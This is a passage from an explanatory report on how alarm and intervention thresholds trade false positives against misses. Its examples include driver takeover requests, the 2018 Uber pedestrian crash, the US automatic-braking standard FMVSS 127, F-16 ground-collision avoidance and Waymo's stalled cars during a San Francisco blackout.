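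*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi et al., 2025) has since tested whether turning alerts on saves lives, in a randomised trial of about 60,000 patients on 45 wards in Saudi Arabia. The software calculated alerts on every ward from the start, but wards began showing them to staff at different, randomly chosen times. After adjustment, patients on wards with visible alerts were about 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days. The alert rule was far simpler than Epic's model or TREWS, requiring any two of fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state.

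About 15% of patients on the screened wards triggered an alert, slightly below the 18% that the Epic model flagged in Michigan. A cut-off that flags roughly one patient in six can therefore be compatible with a real reduction in deaths. The trial compared alerts with no alerts at a single cut-off, as Dartmouth did with its monitors, so it supports having the alarm but doesn't show which cut-off is best. To find that out, researchers would need to randomise wards between two cut-offs and count deaths as well as alerts, much as the Dutch recovery-room trial did with two oxygen limits in 1997.

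## Asking a driver to take over

Under conditional automation, which the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) calls Level 3, a car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself for most of a journey. The driver may read or watch a film, but has to take back control when the car meets a situation it can't handle. *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests* (Berger, Damm and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition. The car's signal to the driver is called a takeover request. Like a bedside alarm, it depends on a person to act, but the driver has only seconds to respond, whereas a nurse who comes minutes late may still help.

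The time budget is the interval between the request and when the system reaches its limits. The share of harm that a request prevents, r, depends largely on what the driver does in that time.

### How long the car waits

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for automated lane keeping systems, which drive on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original rules, which the UN treaty record dates to January 2021, limited these systems to 60 km/h. The 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h.

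When the system knows of an event in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must ask the driver to take over early enough that the car could still stop by itself before getting there. When something unexpected comes up, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, the system must ask as soon as it detects the problem. The car keeps driving while it waits for a response, and the system must make the request more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins to stop, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request began. It may begin stopping immediately only if the car or the system has a severe failure.

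At 130 km/h a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds. It then needs another 160 metres to stop at 4 m/s², the hardest braking that this manoeuvre should normally use. The takeover request for a planned event must therefore come at least 520 metres ahead, unless the car slows down while it waits for the driver. An unexpected obstacle may be much closer, so the regulation also requires emergency braking without the driver when a collision is imminent.

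The automatic stop is a fallback that keeps r above zero when the driver is asleep or ignores the request. It also makes false positives worse. A needless request does little harm if the driver takes the wheel for a minute. But if the driver ignores it, the car may stop in a motorway lane, and the driver cannot switch the system back on until they restart the engine.

### How quickly and how well drivers respond

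Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They were slower when they were holding a device or doing a visual task. Age had no consistent effect.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, reports a meta-analysis in which average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72. Liang and colleagues measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate action, usually turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10%. As with the nurses, a minority of drivers need far longer than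 the mean, and a time budget based on the mean would leave them too little time.

Takeover time also depends on the time budget. In a 2024 experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, drivers took 2.1 seconds on average when they had three seconds, and 3.5 when they had eleven. A fast response can therefore reflect pressure, and very short budgets tend to produce abrupt steering and braking. The review found 38 different measures of how well a takeover went, and no agreed standard. Some researchers count a takeover as good if the car never came close to a collision. Others object that drivers often avoid this by braking abruptly, which is uncomfortable and erodes trust.

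Researchers have recommended time budgets of between 5 and 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate from these recommendations an average buffer of 6 seconds on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. The total of 8.65 seconds is a little under the 10 seconds a driver has under the UN rule before the car starts to stop, so a slow driver has little extra time.

Liang and colleagues calculate that 1,143 takeovers recorded in real cars by four manufacturers took an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the meta-analysis. They treat the gap as a warning about simulators, but the drivers and situations also differed, so the simulator may explain only part of it.

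### Needless and missing requests

*Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and colleagues, 2023) tested how errors affect drivers. In a desktop simulator of a Level 3 car, 70 students took two drives of about 15 minutes, playing Tetris until a voice told them to take over. In the control group, all eight requests were true. In a second group, four of the eight were false, and in a third, the car issued no request at four of eight hazards. The students rated their trust every 25 seconds.

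A clustering program sorted the students into three types. The 31 "believers" trusted the car more as the drive went on. Trust among the 23 "oscillators" swung with the latest event, and the 16 "disbelievers" started with low trust and mostly kept it. If drivers differ this much, one threshold will produce a different r in each. However, the program's 48 inputs included which errors the car had made, so the types partly reflect what the students had experienced. Trust ratings are also an imperfect guide to behaviour. In addition, an emergency stop prevented collisions whenever a student failed to respond.

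An older experiment has better data on what drivers do, though its 64 participants drove the car themselves and only received collision warnings. *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response* (Lees and Lee, 2007) divided them into four groups of 16. During a 27-minute drive, everyone met five dangerous events and 12 mild ones, such as a parking car straightening up. One group had no warnings, one had warnings for the five dangers only, one had warnings for the dangers and the mild events, and one had warnings for the dangers plus 12 at seemingly random moments. The last two systems warned of all five dangers and had the same positive predictive value, 29%.

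Warnings about mild events and random warnings had nearly opposite effects. Drivers braked after 82% of the warnings about mild events and after 35% of the random ones. Some of that difference comes from the events themselves, since people brake for a car in their path with or without a warning. But the earlier warnings also changed how drivers handled the real dangers. Drivers who had received warnings about mild events braked more often than any other group, including the group with perfect warnings, while those who had received random ones slowed down less and swerved more. The random-warning group also trusted the system least, at 2.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.3 for the perfect system and 3.8 for the one that reacted to mild events. Collisions were rare and about equally common in all groups. In the most sudden emergency, at the end of the drive, the type of warning made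 no significant difference.

Positive predictive value alone isn't enough to predict how a driver will respond. A lower threshold on a good sensor should mostly add warnings about real but minor hazards, which a driver who is watching the road can understand, whereas sensor noise produces random warnings. A Level 3 driver looking up from a game has not seen what triggered the request, so even a reasonable false positive may seem random.

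### Compliance and reliance

The psychologist Joachim Meyer argued in papers of 2001 and 2004 that false positives should reduce only compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, and that misses should reduce only reliance, which is trusting that silence means safety. Compliance should depend on how often alarms are true, and reliance on how often silence has hidden a danger.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 students. Each used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge that was hard to read. In 40 of 80 trials the gauge left its safe range, which counted as a failure, and the student had to press a key. One group had no alarm and one had a perfect alarm. A third had an alarm that caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without one. The last group's alarm never sounded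 falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

Students with an alarm prone to false positives took 1.69 seconds to respond when it was right, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with a perfect alarm. Students without an alarm took 0.91 seconds, so the extra false positives made the alarm worse than having no alarm. Misses did not reduce compliance, as students whose alarm often missed failures responded to it in 0.37 seconds.

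A student who trusts a silent alarm can concentrate on the ball, so joystick error before any alarm sounded reflected reliance. The average error was 182 in the group with misses, 243 in the group with false positives, and no more than 131 with a perfect alarm or none. False positives had therefore damaged reliance as well. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice a false alarm at once but may never notice a miss, and that after enough false alarms they may decide the whole system is unreliable. Each group had only seven or eight students, but *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* reports the same asymmetry, in which misses did not affect compliance but false positives reduced reliance too.

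A designer who lowers the threshold to prevent misses may therefore lose some of the driver reliance that fewer misses should bring. In a Level 3 car, this mainly makes the car less useful, since its appeal is that the driver can look away from the road. It doesn't necessarily make the car less safe, because a driver who distrusts the system may watch the road.

*Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?* (2020) describes a simulator experiment in which 48 people used automatic braking that missed hazards, worked perfectly or reacted to hazards that weren't there. Drivers were more vigilant with the less sensitive systems and did better in a potentially fatal failure. But they had been required to monitor the car, and someone absorbed in a film probably would not have benefited in the same way. The extra vigilance must also be weighed against the hazards that a less sensitive system misses.

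The most recent driving evidence mainly concerns compliance. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, showed licensed drivers short dashcam videos and timed how quickly they spotted the hazard. The first experiment, with 46 drivers, had one block with warnings, which missed a fifth of the hazards but were never false. Early warnings sped up responses by about 0.4 seconds. In the second experiment, with 48 drivers, either a fifth or half of the warnings were false, and drivers gained nothing from the true ones at either rate.

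This fits the idea that false positives cause most of the loss in compliance. But the second experiment also added videos without hazards and changed the task, so the comparison isn't clean. Participants found 93% of hazards anyway, which left little room for a warning to help.

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, seem to find the reverse. Their 30 participants approached a foggy crossing 16 times while the car advised them to brake or go on, and its advice was right 100%, 75% or 50% of the time. Trust was higher when the possible error was a false alarm than when it was a miss. But the result is hard to interpret, because the paper describes the false-alarm events as having no pedestrian in one passage and as having one in another.

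| Study | Participants | Needless alarms, as a share of all alarms | Hazards or failures missed | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avetisyan and colleagues | 70 | 50% in one group | 50% in another group | Three patterns of trust |
| Lees and Lee | 64 | 71% in two groups | None | Random alarms reduced trust and braking; alarms about mild hazards increased braking |
| Dixon and colleagues | 32 | 44% in one group | 80% in another group | False positives slowed responses to true alarms from 0.41 to 1.69 seconds |
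| Song and Wolfe, second experiment | 48 | 20% or 50% | 20% or 50% | No faster with warnings than without |

### Asking earlier

A designer chooses how much risk triggers a request and how far ahead the car looks when it estimates that risk. The first experiment by Song and Wolfe shows the advantage of looking further ahead. Drivers correctly located the hazard 0.08 seconds after it appeared when the warning came half a second before it, compared with 0.29 seconds when the warning and hazard came together. The early warning reduced accuracy by only about 3% compared with no warning.

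Those warnings were reliable because the experimenters already knew when each hazard would appear. A real car has to predict it. A vehicle that drifts towards the lane marking usually drifts back, and the earlier the system decides whether this one will, the less evidence it has. Earlier requests will therefore be false more often if the system is to catch the same share of hazards. Planned events don't have this problem, since a motorway exit is as certain at two kilometres as at 200 metres. This is a good reason for the UN rule to require early requests for planned events and immediate requests for unplanned ones.

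An invented example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose that when a car asks four seconds ahead, half of its requests are needed, and drivers prevent 70% of the harm. When it asks ten seconds ahead, it makes requests for the same hazards, but only one in five is needed, and drivers prevent 95% of the harm. For each real hazard, asking early adds three needless requests and prevents another 25% of the harm. Asking early is worthwhile if the harm at stake is more than 12 times the harm done by a needless request, as it is for almost any crash. But if the needless requests make drivers so slow to respond that they prevent only 65% of the harm, asking early is worse than asking late, however large the harm at stake.

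A true request can also seem false if it comes too early, because the driver looks up and sees an empty road. Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which takeovers improve as the time budget grows beyond the driver's takeover time and get worse once the budget is unnecessarily long. There is better evidence for the improvement than for the decline. In one study that tested budgets of up to 60 seconds, 10 seconds was judged acceptable, but in another, 15 seconds was preferred, and that was the longest budget tested. In a third, older drivers liked 45 seconds better than 15.

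Liang and colleagues propose replacing the fixed time budget with a prediction of how long the driver will need to take over, plus a buffer. The prediction could use data from steering and pedal sensors and from a camera that tracks the driver's eyes. In one study, four seconds was the smallest buffer that kept collisions below a preset rate. An adaptive budget would give the longest notice to the drivers who need it and spare others some premature requests, but it depends on predicting takeover time accurately while the car is moving.

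### Graded warnings

Another way to handle the timing problem is to start with a mild warning and strengthen it as the danger becomes clearer. The break-even rule supports this because a soft chime burdens the driver less than a full request, so a lower probability of harm can justify the chime.

The UN rule contains a ladder of this kind. The car must keep checking for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or head movements. If it finds fewer than two in 30 seconds, it gives a warning. If the warning lasts 15 seconds, the car must make a full request to take over. The stronger signal and the stop come later if the driver still doesn't respond. The simulator in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* used a longer ladder for drivers who might have been asleep. A voice announced that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds, a tone sounded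 every five seconds and then continuously for the last five, and the car came to a standstill.

Most of these steps occur when the driver doesn't respond. They help someone who missed the first signal, but they don't make the request more likely to be justified. For that, the steps would have to depend on how strong the evidence of a hazard is. The experiment by Lees and Lee indirectly supports this, because warnings about mild but visible hazards made drivers more ready to brake for serious ones.

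Information can also be given in stages, but the results are less encouraging. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, gave 30 people a robot assistant in a simulated Level 3 car. One version explained everything at once, while the other gave a brief message and added the reasons if the driver asked. Drivers found the brief version more natural. But when a third of the information was wrong, they took over more slowly with both versions and complied less often with the brief one. Everyone used the brief version on the second drive, so compliance may have dropped because drivers had experienced the errors for longer. Overall, drivers accepted 231 of 240 requests.

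Grading also takes time. If the budget is seven seconds and the mild stage lasts four, the driver has three seconds left after the full request, which is close to the average takeover time. Grading therefore suits hazards that the car can detect well in advance.

### From the simulator to the road

Drivers in these experiments meet far more alarms than they would on real roads. Those in the two unreliable groups of Lees and Lee heard about one a mile (17 in about 16 miles). Lees and Lee cite a field test in which 66 drivers covered 49,000 miles with a collision warning system switched on and received about one warning per 100 miles, slightly under half of them false. Packing a year's false positives into half an hour probably exaggerates the cry-wolf effect. But it also gives drivers practice, and people take over faster after an earlier takeover. Simulator studies may therefore underestimate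 how long a driver takes to respond to the first request in months.

Few experiments last long enough to show how trust settles. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, took participants through three drives in a simulated Level 3 car and made the automation fail during the third. Trust fell immediately and then recovered fully. A single failure may therefore do little lasting damage to trust, but the experiment doesn't show what happens when a car asks needlessly every week.

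On real roads, drivers can come to rely on automation within hours. *Do you trust me?* describes a test in which a hidden experimenter in the back seat drove the car while participants believed it was automated. After participants had spent a couple of hours on public roads, a hazard suddenly appeared and the car swerved, but most of them did not intervene. The paper interprets this as a sign of trust, though surprise could also have kept some of them from acting.

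## Automatic emergency braking and the 2018 Uber crash

Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when its sensors detect an imminent collision and the driver has not done enough to prevent it. False positives don't make it less effective, as they do alarms and takeover requests, because nobody has to respond. But a needless hard stop can do much more harm than a needless chime, because the car behind may crash into the one that braked. Engineers therefore have good reason to delay braking until the evidence is stronger. Uber's engineers had built such a delay into the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018.

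### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its experimental driving software. An operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. At 9:58 p.m. a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the following sequence from the car's records.

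| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
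| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible; braking is suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | Operator takes the wheel |

The software detected the woman in good time but took another 4.4 seconds to determine that the car would hit her. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and with them the evidence that she was moving across the road. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk.

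At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software began what Uber called action suppression. It did this whenever avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. The software withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

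Like the 15-second wait that some hospitals add to oxygen alarms, the one-second delay gives a false reading time to correct itself. But the car travelled about 19 metres in that second. Uber was relying on the operator to act during the delay, but the software alerted her only when it was over.

### How much did suppression matter?

When suppression began, the car was travelling at 43 mph (70 km/h) and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Stopping in that distance would have taken steady braking of about 8.4 m/s², above the software's limit of 7 m/s². Uber had also decided that the software should not brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe. Without suppression, the software would therefore probably have sounded the alert and started slowing gently 1.2 seconds before impact instead of 0.2. The operator would still have had less than half of the average takeover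 time in driving studies.

The limits on braking probably mattered more than the delay. Police determined that the Volvo could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, which would have been just enough to stop it if the full force had come at once, 1.2 seconds before the crash. Rough calculations from the NTSB's figures show that if the software had braked from that point as hard as its settings allowed, the car would still have hit the woman at about 50 km/h, compared with the actual 63, because the braking would have taken more than a second to reach full force. With the faster build-up that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 35 km/h.

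The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards it, including most of the last six seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver who first noticed the pedestrian 3.9 seconds before impact could have taken up to 1.9 seconds to begin full braking and still stopped in time.

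The board also listed contributing factors. Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators ineffectively and done too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a system that usually works. The woman had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona had not overseen testing adequately.

The NTSB did not include action suppression in its statement of cause. In its analysis, it accepted that a brief delay may be reasonable in an experimental system, where engineers expect false alarms. It criticised combining the delay with not braking when a crash was unavoidable, because together they removed layers of protection.

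Under the break-even rule, Uber could justify a high braking threshold only if the operator would prevent most of the harm that the software let through. The company had little evidence that she would. It had cut the crew from two people to one in autumn 2017, and it rarely checked the footage from the cameras that recorded operators.

### Why the Volvo's own brakes were off

The XC90 came with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo told investigators this was because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, so each could misread the other's signals, and because Volvo had not designed the brake module to choose between competing commands.

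Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction. The warning came 2.5 seconds before impact, and the braking began 1.4 seconds before. The car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real result might have been worse. However, a British test on a closed track also found that the car either avoided a dummy or slowed greatly before hitting it.

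Volvo's system would have started braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software detected the emergency, so the difference in outcome came largely from braking hard at once. In the avoided collisions, slowing the car also gave the woman time to walk clear.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had removed action suppression and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash. It had also changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's system could stay on. Uber reported no increase in needless hard braking, but it was now testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. At that speed, a car can stop for a stationary object if it brakes about 0.6 seconds before it would otherwise hit it, compared with 1.1 seconds at 45 mph. The software therefore didn't have to predict as far ahead, so the result is weak evidence about false positives at the speed of the crash.

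### A standard that tests for both errors

A regulator that tested only whether cars avoid collisions would encourage carmakers to set very low braking thresholds. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) also included tests for needless braking in Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, which it issued in May 2024. The current text is in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) under the title *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*.

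| Situation | Speed of the tested car | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped car ahead, driver does not brake | 10–80 km/h | No contact |
| Stopped car ahead, driver brakes | 70–100 km/h | No contact |
| Car 12–40 m ahead brakes at 0.3–0.5 g | 50 or 80 km/h | No contact |
| Adult crosses from the right, day or night | 10–60 km/h | No contact |
| Child emerges from behind parked cars, daylight | 10–50 km/h | No contact |
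| Steel plate lies flat in the lane | 80 km/h | Less than 0.25 g of added braking |
| Two parked cars stand 4.5 m apart, with the lane between them clear | 80 km/h | Less than 0.25 g of added braking |

The 0.25 g limit is about 2.5 m/s², a little over a quarter of the Volvo's full braking in Tempe. Road crews cover holes with steel plates, which can register as obstacles on some sensors. Outside the test track, the system must work at up to 145 km/h for vehicles ahead and 73 km/h for pedestrians. Manufacturers may not install a switch that turns it off, with a few exceptions such as police cars, so most drivers annoyed by false braking can't disable the system the way people disable oversensitive smoke alarms.

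Carmakers and suppliers objected to the false-activation tests. Volkswagen and Hyundai questioned whether the two scenarios resembled real driving, and a suppliers' group argued that makers could program a car to pass any specific test. NHTSA replied in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* that the tests guard against known weaknesses of earlier sensors and are only a minimum requirement. Consumer Reports wanted the limit on automatic braking in these tests to be zero. The agency answered that slight automatic braking is hard to distinguish from the slowing caused by wind or tyre friction, and that braking below 0.25 g is unlikely to cause a crash.

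The suppliers' point is strong because the tests check only two harmless scenes, while the false-positive rate on the road depends on thousands of different ones. A car could pass both tests and still brake needlessly every few weeks at a curve or a shadow.

The larger dispute concerned the no-contact requirement. Toyota, Volkswagen and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade body, asked NHTSA to reconsider it. They argued that avoiding all contact at high speed requires braking before the system can tell whether the danger is real. Toyota said no system can predict what the driver ahead intends to do, and Volkswagen pointed out that a pedestrian may change course. Both companies asked the agency to allow contact at up to 10 km/h.

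NHTSA refused the petitioners' request in November 2024. It called the predicted rise in false positives speculative because the petitioners had supplied no data on its size (Federal Register, 2024). The agency estimated that letting cars touch pedestrians at low speed would cause 2,192 more minor injuries, 34 more moderate or serious injuries and one more death each year. It also said it could order recalls if a system braked needlessly too often.

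However, NHTSA had no data on the size of the rise either. Its cost-benefit analysis assumed that false positives would be as common under the new standard as in existing cars. The agency defended this assumption by noting that the estimated benefits were 17 to 21 times the costs, which leaves a wide margin for error. It expected the standard to save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year. Needless braking would have to cause many crashes to cancel out those benefits, so the standard is probably worthwhile even if the makers are partly right. But a large total benefit does not show that the last few km/h of required performance are worth requiring.

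The makers also assumed that sensors and software would stay as they are, while NHTSA expected better systems to reduce both kinds of error. In NHTSA's 2023 tests of six cars, one car avoided contact at least once in every lead-vehicle scenario, but in the hardest scenario it hit the car ahead in three of five runs, at about 5 km/h or less. In separate tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary target at 70 km/h in every run rose from 10% to 56% between the 2023 and 2024 model years.

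The standard is now in doubt. In January 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked a federal appeals court to review it, and in February the court put the case on hold while the new administration reviewed the rule (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). In November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary. The 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts the proposal.

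### Crashes prevented and needless stops

Field data show large benefits even from systems that makers designed for easier tests. NHTSA cites a 2020 IIHS estimate that automatic braking reduces front-to-rear crashes by 50% and a 2022 estimate that pedestrian detection reduces pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27%. The effect is probably smaller for pedestrians because they are harder to detect and can step into the road with little warning. About three-quarters of pedestrian deaths occur in the dark, so the new standard includes night tests.

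Much less is known about needless braking. The largest figures come from an investigation of the 2017–2022 Honda CR-V and 2018–2022 Honda Accord. By 2024 NHTSA had received 1,294 complaints that these cars had braked without cause. Together with reports from Honda and other sources, the complaints included 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries that may be related to the braking. Some owners said dealers could not reproduce the problem or called it normal operation.

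A separate investigation covers the 2019–2022 Honda Insight and Passport. In 2025 NHTSA listed 106 complaints to the agency and 412 reports to Honda, or 475 incidents after removing duplicates. The incidents included three crashes and eight injuries but no deaths. Carmakers have also recalled cars for this fault, as Tesla did in 2021.

These numbers show that false positives can hurt people, but they aren't enough to calculate a rate. Many drivers never report a sudden stop that ends harmlessly, while others may report one that was justified by a hazard they didn't see. The complaints also don't include how often the same cars braked correctly, so nobody can calculate the positive predictive value from them.

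To collect better data, NHTSA had considered requiring cars to record key information whenever automatic braking cut their speed by more than 20 km/h. Volkswagen objected that judging whether a stop was justified usually requires camera images, which most current cars cannot store. The standard contains no such requirement, so investigators still depend heavily on complaints.

### Waiting until the last safe moment

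The F-16 fighter has an automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) that takes over when the aircraft is about to fly into the ground. The US Air Force began fitting it in 2014, mainly to save pilots who are disoriented or have lost consciousness in a tight turn. The system continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began an emergency recovery, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. When the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about 5 g and then returns control to the pilot.

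Fighter pilots often fly low and dive steeply on purpose, so an early trigger would interrupt them constantly. The designers made the system wait until the last moment at which recovery is still reliable. By then, a conscious pilot who meant to pull up would almost always have done so, which makes a false positive unlikely. Waiting reduces protection only slightly, since the recovery still works.

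This depends on knowing when the last moment is. The ground doesn't move, the map gives its height, and engineers have measured how the aircraft responds to its controls. For example, a 5 g pull-up from a 30-degree dive at 200 metres per second loses roughly 140 metres of height, plus 100 metres for each second spent rolling upright. The designers can add a margin for errors in the map and in the aircraft's estimated position. The sky above is usually empty, so a needless recovery rarely endangers anyone.

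Roads meet these conditions only in part. A car's computer can estimate its stopping distance, but wet or worn surfaces change it, and another car may be close behind. People and vehicles also move in ways that can't be predicted from a map. In Tempe, Uber's software would have had to start braking about two seconds before impact to stop within its own limits. At that point it still classified the woman as a bicycle travelling along the next lane.

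How late a car can brake also depends on its speed. If it decelerates at 9 m/s², a car at 40 km/h can start braking about 0.6 seconds before it would hit a stationary obstacle and still stop in time. Swerving two metres to the side takes roughly a second at any speed, so by then it is almost certainly too late for the driver to steer clear. At 80 km/h the car must brake about 1.2 seconds ahead, when an alert driver might still be about to swerve. NHTSA doubts that swerving is usually safer, since it requires free space in the next lane and good control of the car. But a driver who has that space and intends to use it will experience the braking as a false positive. When a car approaches a stationary obstacle slowly on a dry road, a late trigger can therefore work much as it does in the F-16. At higher speeds, or around people who may change direction, the car often has to brake while it is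 still uncertain whether there will be a collision.

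## Remote help for Waymo cars in the San Francisco blackout

Waymo runs driverless taxis. When the software can't determine with confidence how to proceed, it sends a question to remote staff, and in some situations the car stands still until somebody answers. A car stopped at a junction can wait while a person checks its plan, unlike a car about to hit something, which has only a second or two to act. The pause is an intervention, and it is a false positive if the car would have crossed safely anyway. It normally lasts a few seconds. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic signals across San Francisco, and cars sent so many requests at once that the staff fell behind, which left cars standing in the road.

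### What remote staff can do

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that remote staff respond to requests from the software, which can use or reject their advice. They do not watch particular cars. According to Waymo's February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, the system matches each request with an available worker, who answers it and returns to a shared pool. The tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Staff cannot steer or brake. The nearest thing to remote driving is a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph. By February, Waymo had used it only in training.

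Remote staff answer the software's questions in seconds on average, and the software resolves most of them before an answer arrives. It also requests help in some ambiguous situations where it could proceed with confidence. The threshold for requesting help is therefore low, which makes sense for such a quick check. But r is below 1 even when staff answer promptly, because their answers can be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it wrong information.

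Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask staff to confirm that it is safe to go. According to the letter to Markey, the software stays in charge of the car while it waits for advice. But Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, the state regulator, that cars that ask for confirmation at a dark signal wait until staff respond.

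### The evening of 20 December

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. The times below come from Waymo's filing to the regulator and from the city's reply, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | First signals go dark; Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 p.m. | First fire crew at the substation finds a Waymo car blocking traffic and has to move it |
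| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above normal and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a stalled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers ask Waymo to move a car that is blocking firefighters on Grant Avenue |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
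| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day |

Waymo says in a blog post from the following week, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It attributes the stoppages to a spike in confirmation requests, which created a backlog and delayed the answers.

Waymo first withheld the number of stops as a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), but released it three weeks later. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) mistakenly describes these as more than 1,500 cars. The count includes stops caused by ordinary congestion, so it overstates the effect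 of the backlog, but it also counts an hour-long blockage the same as a two-minute stop. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its roadside crews or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars.

The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stalled car held up a public transit vehicle for 41 minutes. The city says that the count is too low, because its staff had more urgent work than recording such incidents, and that it can't cleanly separate the cars' effects from those of the blackout. The backlog probably doesn't explain every incident, since the car at the substation was in the way more than two hours before the requests surged.

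Emergency dispatchers who wanted a car moved had to wait in another queue, for Waymo's hotline. They called it 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), Waymo said at a city hearing in March that the surge in requests had slowed the hotline too. But the hotline had also failed on an afternoon in June 2025, when five calls got no effective response until the mayor texted Waymo.

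Early commentators suspected a different cause. Experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) thought the blackout had cut the mobile connection between the cars and the staff. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies driverless car safety, told Fortune that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought the company could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as they began to have trouble.

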